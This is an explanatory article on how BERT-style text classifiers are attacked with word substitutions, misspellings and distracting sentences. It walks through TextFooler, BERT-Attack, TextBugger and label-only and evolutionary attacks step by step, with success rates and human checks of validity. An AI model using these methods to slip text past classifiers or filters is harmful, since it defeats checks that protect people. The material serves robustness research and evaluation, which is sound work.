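# Robustness of BERT-style language models to adversarial text, and information-theoretic training

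## What are BERT-style models, and what does it mean to attack one with text?

Google researchers released BERT, a neural network for processing text, in October 2018. It converts a passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small extra layer converts those vectors into a decision, such as whether a film review is favourable. RoBERTa (2019) and DeBERTa (2020) keep the same general design, but RoBERTa mainly changed the training and DeBERTa changed how the network handles word order. BERT-style models often score above 90% on standard classification tests, but many of their correct answers become wrong when someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms.

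Researchers call resistance to such alterations adversarial robustness. Some methods for improving it come from information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. One of these, a 2020 training method called InfoBERT, limits some of the information that the model's internal vectors carry about the text and strengthens other information.

### From text to prediction

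*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline that first splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while rarer words are split into several pieces, such as "flight" and "less" for "flightless". Every input starts with a special classification token (CLS), and a separator token goes between the two texts if the task involves a pair.

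The embedding layer then gives each piece a vector, which is the sum of separate vectors for the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or the second text. In the smaller model, BERT-base, each vector has 768 numbers. Neighbouring words don't affect the embedding at this stage, so a given piece at a given position has the same embedding in every sentence.

Context enters through self-attention. In each layer the network computes three new vectors for every piece, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The updated vector for piece $i$ is a weighted mixture of the values of all pieces, with weights

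$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A large dot product between the query of one piece and the key of another therefore gives the second piece a large share in the first one's new vector. BERT-base has 12 such layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights working in parallel, and about 110 million adjustable parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

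For classification, BERT uses only the final vector of the CLS token, $C$. A classification head multiplies $C$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per label, and a softmax (exponentiate each score, divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$. For a two-way task on BERT-base, $W$ has just 1,536 entries. Replacing one word changes only a few vectors at the embedding layer, plus the positions of later pieces if the new word splits into a different number of pieces. After the first attention layer, the replacement affects every vector, including the CLS vector.

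Training sets the parameters in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. BERT's pretraining uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. It selects 15% of the pieces at random, hides most of them behind a mask symbol, and adjusts the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source, a task that RoBERTa drops. Fine-tuning adds the head to the pretrained network and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Reproducing any of Devlin and colleagues' results from the pretrained model takes at most an hour on a single Google accelerator.

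Most of the experiments on robustness use a handful of public datasets:

- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model must label positive or negative.
- IMDB poses the same question about whole reviews, which average 208 words.
- AG News asks which of four topics a short news item belongs to; the items average 44 words.
- SNLI and MNLI are tests of natural language inference: given two sentences, does the first entail the second, contradict it, or neither? MNLI draws its sentences from several genres.
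- SQuAD gives a question and a Wikipedia passage, and the model must mark the stretch of the passage that answers the question.

SQuAD needs a different head. During fine-tuning, the model learns a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. It then selects the stretch from piece $i$ to piece $j$ with the highest $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, where $T_i$ is the final vector of piece $i$.

### What counts as an adversarial example

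In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" made it label the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

To make this exact, let $f(x)$ be the model's label for a text $x$ and $o(x)$ the label a human reader would give. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, count an altered text $x'$ as adversarial when

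$$f(x) = o(x) = o(x') \quad \text{but} \quad f(x') \neq o(x').$$

The model must have labeled the original text correctly, and the altered text must change the model's label but not the human label. The embedding of each word may also move by no more than a distance $\epsilon$, or $\lVert t_i - t'_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$.

A program searching through thousands of candidate texts cannot ask a person to judge each one, so working definitions use criteria that a computer can check. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) requires that $f(x')$ differ from the true label and that a similarity score between $x$ and $x'$ stay above a threshold, by default 0.84. A separate neural network produces the score by encoding both texts as vectors and comparing their directions. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) assumes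 in its notation that the altered text keeps the original's label.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use a more general scheme, in which an attack has a goal (usually any wrong label) and whatever constraints suit the situation. The constraints may concern meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. Morris and colleagues also point out that a change can preserve the meaning but alter the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that involves telling Modern from Early Modern English.

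The idea came to text from image recognition, where it is much tidier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered an image $x$ with true label $y$ by computing

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, a picture of a panda became a "gibbon" to the classifier, an example that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces. Their explanation is that small changes add up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with $m = 0.01$ the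 shift is already about 10.5.

Text is made of discrete words, so it has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 0.007. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss at a word's embedding, but a step along that gradient generally lands on a vector that belongs to no word. The attacker has to choose from a list of actual words, and the choice at one position affects which choices work at the others. Two images with different pixels can also look identical to a person, whereas two different sentences are never quite indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues note. Definitions of adversarial examples for text therefore rely heavily on meaning.

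### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and gray-box cases lie in between. If the model returns probabilities, a black-box attacker can delete one word at a time, note how far the probability of the correct label falls, and concentrate on the words whose removal lowers it most. If the model returns only a label, most changes have no visible effect until one flips the answer.

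Li and colleagues showed that the way a defence combines its predictions can distort a test of its robustness. The defence SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. On AG News, against the word-substitution attack TextFooler, SAFER classified 31.8% of texts correctly when it averaged the copies' raw scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Accuracy on unaltered text was 94.3% with both methods. Voting makes the outputs nearly all-or-nothing, so an attacker who relies on gradual changes in score gets little information from them. Li and colleagues therefore consider comparisons with voting defences potentially unfair, and recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a defence works.

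An attacker may also have no access to the target model. NIST describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. Many of these examples work because different models share mistakes.

Researchers test robustness in two ways. In a direct attack, they search for new altered texts by querying the model under evaluation. The other way relies on transfer and uses a fixed adversarial test set, whose texts were altered or written once and are reused for every later model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built such a set, AdvGLUE, from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. For the word-level part, they attacked three stand-ins for later models: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. They kept a text made against one stand-in only if it also fooled the other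 two, discarded texts with more than 15% of the words changed, and had human annotators check the labels. ELECTRA, a related model that was not a stand-in, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

Other fixed sets rely on people or on templates. For ANLI (Adversarial NLI), annotators wrote inference examples to fool a current model. The researchers then retrained the model on those examples, and annotators tried to fool the stronger version. In AdvSQuAD, the passage ends with an added distracting sentence that shares words with the question and looks like an answer.

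Fixed sets of adversarial texts are easy to reuse, and people only need to vet them once. But the texts target models other than the one being tested. A good score on AdvGLUE means that a model avoids errors that BERT and RoBERTa make, but it is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could find by querying that model directly. A method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

### Measuring robustness

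Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one; texts that were wrong from the start count as wrong. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attacker manages to turn into errors. If $A$ is clean accuracy and $U$ is accuracy under attack on the same texts,

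$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A - U}{A} = 1 - \frac{U}{A}.$$

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2022) reports that ordinary BERT-base has 93.2% clean accuracy on SST-2 and 25.3% under the TextFooler attack. Out of 1,000 sentences, the model would get 932 right before the attack and 253 after it. The attack would therefore flip 679 of the 932 correct answers, a success rate of 72.9%. The paper gives 72.7%, probably because clean accuracy on the attacked sample differed slightly from the overall figure.

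Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank defences differently. In the AG News tests by Li and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded against 58.7% of the correct answers of RanMASK, a defence that hides random words, and 58.9% of those of a model trained on extra adversarial texts. RanMASK did very slightly better on that measure, but its clean accuracy was lower (91.7% versus 94.4%), so it gave fewer correct answers under attack (37.9% versus 38.6%).

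Gaps that small are weak evidence of a real difference anyway. With 1,000 attacked texts and an accuracy near 25%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±2.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attacked only 200 IMDB texts, so for an accuracy near 50% the margin is about ±7 points.

Comparing results between papers is even riskier. For ordinary BERT under TextFooler, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy of 9.1% on AG News and 0.8% on IMDB, while Li and colleagues report 19.1% and 10.3%. The two papers used different attack settings. Li and colleagues allowed changes to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, with at most 50 candidate replacements per word, while Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 15% throughout. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the attack and its settings as well as the model. Many papers also report the average number of queries per text, because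 a defence can force the attacker to make more queries even when the attack succeeds.

All of these figures should be read alongside clean accuracy. For example, a classifier that always answers "positive" is perfectly robust because it ignores the text. On a balanced test set, it scores 50% both clean and under attack, with an attack success rate of zero. Its accuracy under attack is therefore much higher than BERT-base's on SST-2.

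### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory puts a number on "nothing" and on everything short of it. The entropy of a variable $Y$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A label that is positive or negative with equal probability has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a label that is always positive has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Mutual information is the difference:

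$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

It is never negative, it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it is the same in both directions.

Take a cue, such as the presence or absence of some phrase, that agrees with a balanced two-way label 90% of the time, equally often for either label. Before anyone checks the cue, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

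$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the cue carries about 0.53 bits about the label. Bits do not track accuracy in a straight line: a cue that agrees 75% of the time carries only 0.19. A cue that *disagrees* 90% of the time carries the same 0.53, since one can simply reverse it.

The formula depends only on probabilities, not on how easily someone could change the cue. If the overall meaning of a review and the word "perfect" each agreed with the label 90% of the time, each would carry 0.53 bits, even though one substitution is enough to remove the word.

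For a BERT-style model, the relevant quantities are $I(X;T)$, the information that an internal representation $T$ carries about the input text $X$, and $I(Y;T)$, the information it carries about the label $Y$. The same definitions apply, with integrals replacing sums where the vectors are continuous, but nobody can evaluate them exactly. In BERT-large, a 44-word news item at one piece per word yields 45,056 numbers at the embedding layer, and the formula requires their joint probability distribution. Wang and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, therefore train with upper or lower bounds on mutual information that a program can estimate from samples.

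## How do word-substitution attacks work, and how often do they succeed?

Most word-substitution attacks find the words that most influence a model's answer, then replace them one at a time until the answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced a standard example, TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%. TextFooler needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters.

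### TextFooler step by step

One text that fooled BERT is a sentence pair from SNLI. The first sentence is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the second is "The child is at the beach." The first neither entails nor contradicts the second, because people can hold beach balls anywhere. TextFooler alters only the second sentence.

It begins by deleting each word in turn and submitting the shortened text to BERT. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

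$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting the word changes the model's label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. For example, a word whose removal lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.3. If its removal lowers that probability to 0.3 and raises a wrong label's probability from 0.05 to 0.6, it scores 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15. TextFooler sorts the words by this score and discards function words such as "the" and "at", which leaves "child" and "beach".

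Next, the attack looks for replacements for the most important word. It uses a table of word embeddings, separate from BERT's own, in which synonyms have similar vectors. It takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). It then drops candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

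TextFooler submits the remaining versions to BERT. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. In this case, TextFooler had to change both words before BERT misclassified the sentence, which had become "The youngster is at the shore."

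This search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice. Ten replaceable words with 50 candidates each allow about $10^{17}$ different texts, but TextFooler tests at most 500 of them, plus the deletions. It can therefore miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect search.

### Taking candidates from BERT

TextFooler uses the same list of candidates for a word in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes candidates from the word predictions that BERT learns to make in pretraining. It ranks words by masking them rather than deleting them, then runs the original text through a pretrained BERT once and keeps the $K$ most likely words at each position.

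The attack leaves the text unmasked during this run. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing would lead BERT to rank words related to cats above "dog". BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms even when the word is visible, so for sentiment tasks the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary. When a word consists of several pieces, the attack combines the candidates for each piece and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most plausible.

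In one example from Li, Ma and colleagues, a long film review ends with "i highly recommend it". Replacing "highly" with "inordinately" changed the model's label from positive to negative.

The table compares the two attacks' performance against BERT. The three numbers for each attack are accuracy under attack, the average share of words changed, and the average number of queries per text. Yelp contains business reviews. For SNLI and MNLI, the attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

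| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% / 12.8% / 743 | 5.1% / 4.1% / 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% / 6.1% / 1,134 | 11.4% / 4.4% / 454 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% / 22.0% / 357 | 10.6% / 15.4% / 213 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% / 18.5% / 60 | 7.4% / 12.4% / 16 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% / 15.2% / 78 | 7.9% / 8.8% / 19 |

These figures correspond to attack success rates of about 85% to 96%. BERT-Attack's main advantage is that it changes fewer words and needs fewer queries. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT did somewhat better than older networks. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, to 0.3%.

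### Misspelling words

Other attacks change characters. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, which finds the important words and swaps two adjacent letters or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". The models it attacked predate BERT, and many used a fixed dictionary of whole words that mapped any misspelling to a single "unknown" entry. A small typo therefore removed all the information the model had learned about the word.

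TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), combines misspellings with word substitution. For each important word it generates five "bugs" and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. For "foolish" they are:

- inserting a space ("f oolish")
- deleting a letter ("folish")
- swapping two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh")
- using a lookalike character ("fo0lish")
- choosing a word with a similar embedding ("silly").

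On long texts TextBugger saves queries by first finding the sentences that matter most and then ranking the words within them.

BERT usually doesn't need to replace a misspelled word with a single "unknown" entry, because it can split the word into smaller pieces. But the pieces may have little to do with the original word, and BERT remains vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues, who let attacks alter at most 15% of the words, found that DeepWordBug reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 25.3%. TextBugger reduced it to 42.2% on AG News, and from 91.5% to 5.7% on IMDB.

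Other writing systems allow other small changes. Arabic writers normally omit most diacritics, the marks that indicate short vowels. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five Arabic and multilingual BERT-style models on classifying the sentiment of tweets. Inserting diacritics reduced the accuracy of some models by 92%. Changing conjunctions reduced accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing whole sentences reduced it by 76% on average.

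### How limits on the attack change the result

Zhang and colleagues also attacked BERT on SST-2 without their 15% limit on altered words. Removing the limit lowered BERT's accuracy from 25.3% to 5.6% under TextFooler and from 20.7% to 6.2% under BERT-Attack, but only from 35.3% to 27.9% under TextBugger. The limit matters a lot for short texts, since 15% of a 20-word sentence is three words. BERT's 25.3% under TextFooler therefore includes many sentences that the attack could have flipped by replacing a fourth or fifth word.

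In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, BERT's accuracy fell as attacks considered more candidate substitutes per word, but declined little further beyond about 50. A longer list gives the attacker more options, but the extra words are less likely to be real synonyms. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, a set of film-review sentences, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They suggest that the filter's encoder isn't sensitive enough to changes of meaning in SNLI's short texts, so the filter probably did little there.

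Li, Xu and colleagues also capped the number of queries at the text's length times the number of candidates per word. For an average AG News item, the cap is 44 × 50 = 2,200 queries. TextFooler used only 317 queries on average against BERT, so the cap rarely affects it. But attacks that search more thoroughly performed poorly under the cap, including genetic algorithms, which keep many altered versions of a text and combine them.

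### Gradients, labels and evolution

A white-box attacker can rank words by gradients instead of deleting them one by one. The white-box version of TextBugger computes how fast the correct label's probability changes with each word's embedding, and one backward pass through the network gives the answer for every word. If $x_i$ is the original embedding and $x'_i$ the replacement, the change in the output $F$ is approximately

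$$\Delta F \approx (x'_i - x_i) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The approximation is good for small changes to an embedding, but replacing a word can change the embedding a lot. The attacker still has to run the model to check whether a promising replacement works.

An attacker who sees only labels has no ranking of words to start from, so label-only attacks begin by replacing words at random until the label changes. This usually alters the text heavily. The attack then restores original words or finds better replacements while keeping the wrong label.

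Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made this second stage more efficient in *LBA*. Their attack proposes a random synonym at one of the altered positions and gives the resulting text $x'$ a score

$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x', x),$$

where $x$ is the original text. $A$ is higher for positions whose replacement has often produced a wrong label so far. $Q$ measures quality, with half of its weight on reducing the number of altered words and the rest on similarity, grammar and fluency. The attack compares the score with that of the current text and decides, partly at random, whether to accept the proposal. It only queries the model after accepting one, so a rejected proposal costs nothing. The random element occasionally lets through a worse text, which helps the search avoid dead ends.

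Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on 500 texts from each of four datasets, testing three different limits on the number of queries per text. The table compares the success rates of label-only attacks with those of TextFooler, which had access to probabilities.

| Dataset | Query limits | Label-only attacks | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 / 100 / 150 | 90.7% / 93.6% / 94.6% | 13.7% / 51.9% / 73.2% |
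| AG News | 100 / 200 / 300 | 78.0% / 86.0% / 87.7% | 16.1% / 36.2% / 55.9% |
| Yelp | 200 / 400 / 600 | 97.1% / 99.4% / 99.6% | 32.2% / 63.0% / 80.1% |
| IMDB | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 87.3% / 88.8% / 93.3% | 40.3% / 66.0% / 75.0% |

The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler despite having less information. They can change many words before their first query, while TextFooler starts by using one query per word to rank the words. An average AG News item has 43 words, so a limit of 100 queries leaves 57, barely more than TextFooler may need to test all the candidates for one word.

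All five label-only attacks in the comparison have the same success rates because they start with the same random procedure. LBA alters the text less, changing 14.0% of the words on MR with 50 queries, compared with 21.6% for the next best label-only method. But ten volunteers gave only 70.4% of its altered MR texts the original label, so some of the successful attacks probably changed the meaning. The label-only attacks also succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR texts under the smallest limit.

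*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) also returns to genetic algorithms. Its attack, GAversary, maintains a population of altered texts, each stored as a list of word replacements. In each generation, it favours the texts that bring the model closest to an error, and it creates new texts by mixing the replacements of two parent texts and then changing another word. GAversary can therefore later drop a replacement that TextFooler would have kept.

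Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE, which draws candidate words from BERT, and A2T, which ranks words by gradients. On MR, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, a success rate of 77%. Accuracy was 36.5% under BAE and 59.8% under A2T. On AG News, GAversary cut accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, a success rate of 23%, while BAE and A2T left it above 81%.

GAversary's advantage comes partly from looser rules. It doesn't check parts of speech or sentence similarity, and on MR it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 12.0% for A2T. It also used 133 queries per text, while A2T used 18. GAversary's AG News result is much weaker than what Jin and colleagues got with TextFooler in 2019, but TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words and GAversary changed 12.3%. The experiments differ too much to rank the two attacks.

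### ANLI and adversarial SQuAD

People can also look for a model's mistakes directly. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by giving paid writers a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction". The writers had to compose a sentence that fit the label but that the model would label wrongly. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model erred, at least two other people checked the target label.

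One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A writer added the claim that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model classified the claim as entailed by the passage, but the passage contradicts it.

The researchers ran three rounds, starting with attacks on BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second and third rounds, they used groups of RoBERTa models trained on more data, including the examples from earlier rounds. The third round also added passages from news, fiction and other genres. The writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the other two. The training sets contain about 163,000 examples in total, including many that the model got right. The 3,200 test examples are all confirmed errors by the model under attack, so BERT-large scores 0% on the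 first round's test set.

ANLI has no original texts to compare with the adversarial ones, so a low score shows that a model often gets these inferences wrong, but not whether a small edit would change its answer.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to passages. According to *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), the main version, AddSent, changes names and other key words in the question, invents a false answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement. If a question asks which city an engineer moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague, the distractor might say that a painter moved to Chicago in 1881. The correct answer is still Prague, but the new sentence shares many words with the question.

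Word substitution exposes oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a change that it should ignore. Jia and Liang contrast this with what they call overstability, which their distractors expose. An overstable model fails to notice that the changed words make the sentence irrelevant. AddSent is predictable because it puts the distractor last and takes false answers from a fixed set. A model trained on such examples could learn to ignore the last sentence without understanding the question any better.

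### Why the models fail

A common explanation for why these attacks succeed is that the models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that an attacker can easily change. The idea comes from research on images, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to text. For example, "highly" before "recommend" may be a good sign that a film review is positive. A model that relies on this word rather than on the recommendation will do well on ordinary reviews but fail when an attacker replaces "highly" with "inordinately".

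There is good evidence that a few words have a disproportionate influence. When Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words, while changing the same share of each text, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues found a smaller difference on MNLI. BERT's accuracy was 7.9% when BERT-Attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it chose words at random, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. On these short texts, the weakness therefore extends beyond a few key words.

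Words like "awful" should influence a sentiment classifier, however. Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether models rely on such words, using SST-2, where annotators had labelled the sentiment of individual words. They set each word's embedding to zero, measured how far the correct label's probability dropped, and added up the drops for words whose sentiment matched the sentence's. For an ordinary model on texts that TextFooler had altered, the total was −7.9%, so these words pushed the model slightly away from the correct answer. In one sentence, the model gave weight to "perhaps" and "the" rather than "joyless".

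This result is weaker than it looks because the score measures support for the correct label, and the model classified only 2.7% of those altered texts correctly. A model that is almost always wrong will tend to score badly whatever the cause of its errors. The test would be more convincing if it showed that the model also gave little weight to sentiment words in the original texts.

If models fail because they all learn the same fragile patterns from the data, a text that fools one should often fool another. This holds for ANLI. A BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 28.9% on the second round's examples, which people had written to fool RoBERTa, and guessing would score about 33%. TextFooler's examples on SNLI also transferred fairly well. Those it made against BERT reduced the accuracy of two older networks from around 85% to 58.2% and 54.6%. But on IMDB, two other networks correctly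 classified about 85% of the texts that had fooled BERT, compared with 89% to 90% of ordinary reviews. Most of the weaknesses that TextFooler found on IMDB were specific to BERT, so shared patterns in the data can't be the whole explanation.

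## Are the altered texts fair tests?

An attack counts as successful when the model's label changes, which assumes that the correct label has stayed the same. That assumption often fails. One review in the MR dataset says that the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would also judge the altered review negative, so BERT's new label isn't clearly an error.

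Altered texts whose meaning has changed inflate attack success rates. They also distort comparisons between defences, because a model that still labels such a text "positive" is counted as robust when it has failed to detect the change.

### Does the meaning survive?

Papers that introduce attacks usually report that people accept the altered texts. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people give it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an attack based on a genetic algorithm, also reports that people classified its texts correctly. But these studies often had very few participants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted two in the TextFooler study and three in the one for BERT-Attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025), another attack paper, relied on four.

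In a larger check, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful altered texts for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one beside its original to ten paid online workers, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. The wording of the question matters because people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

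Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied individual word replacements instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks on BERT, ten workers rated whether 100 word replacements, shown within a window of 11 words, preserved the meaning. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". The share of replacements scoring above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS (which takes synonyms from a dictionary), 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

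Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of fully valid texts as

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words and $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, but a text with three has a chance of only 1.4%. The total came to about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

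The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overestimates the share of valid texts, since readers probably tolerate one odd word better than several. But good replacements may also cluster in texts that contain more words with close synonyms. If they clustered completely, nearly 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid rather than 4%. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore much less certain than the ratings of single words.

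### Stricter similarity limits

If the attacks accept poor synonyms, an obvious remedy is to raise the similarity that they require. Morris and colleagues asked workers to rate word pairs and sentence pairs at different levels of similarity, then set the limits where people agreed on average that the meaning survived. This gave a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word embeddings, compared with 0.5 in the TextFooler settings they describe, and 0.98 between sentence vectors from a BERT-based encoder. They also added a grammar checker. The search procedure stayed the same, but it now rarely succeeded against BERT:

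| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter limits | Meaning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 / 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 / 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 / 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word limit caused most of the drop in success rates. Removing it raised them to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. A more thorough search didn't raise them much either. On MR, a genetic algorithm under the same strict limits succeeded 12.0% of the time, despite using about 160 times as many queries.

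Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its sentence limit. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original, at the same threshold, cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

These lower rates do not estimate how often a valid attack exists because, as Hauser and colleagues point out, limits as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude many replacements that people accept. But some of the remaining attacks show plain errors by the model. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" was enough to make BERT call the sentence positive.

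### A changed meaning can leave the label intact

An altered text can keep its correct label without keeping its meaning. For example, a review changed from "superb" to "decent" is still positive. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. Some of the reviews were unaltered, and others had been altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

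Participants identified the original sentiment of 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly different from the result for unaltered text. The figure was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and only 55.4% for BAE, where guessing would give about 50%. BERT-Attack and BAE both take their replacement words from BERT, which can suggest antonyms. Participants gave TextFooler's texts an average of only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so TextFooler looks poor if a fair test must preserve meaning, but fairly good if it only has to preserve the sentiment label.

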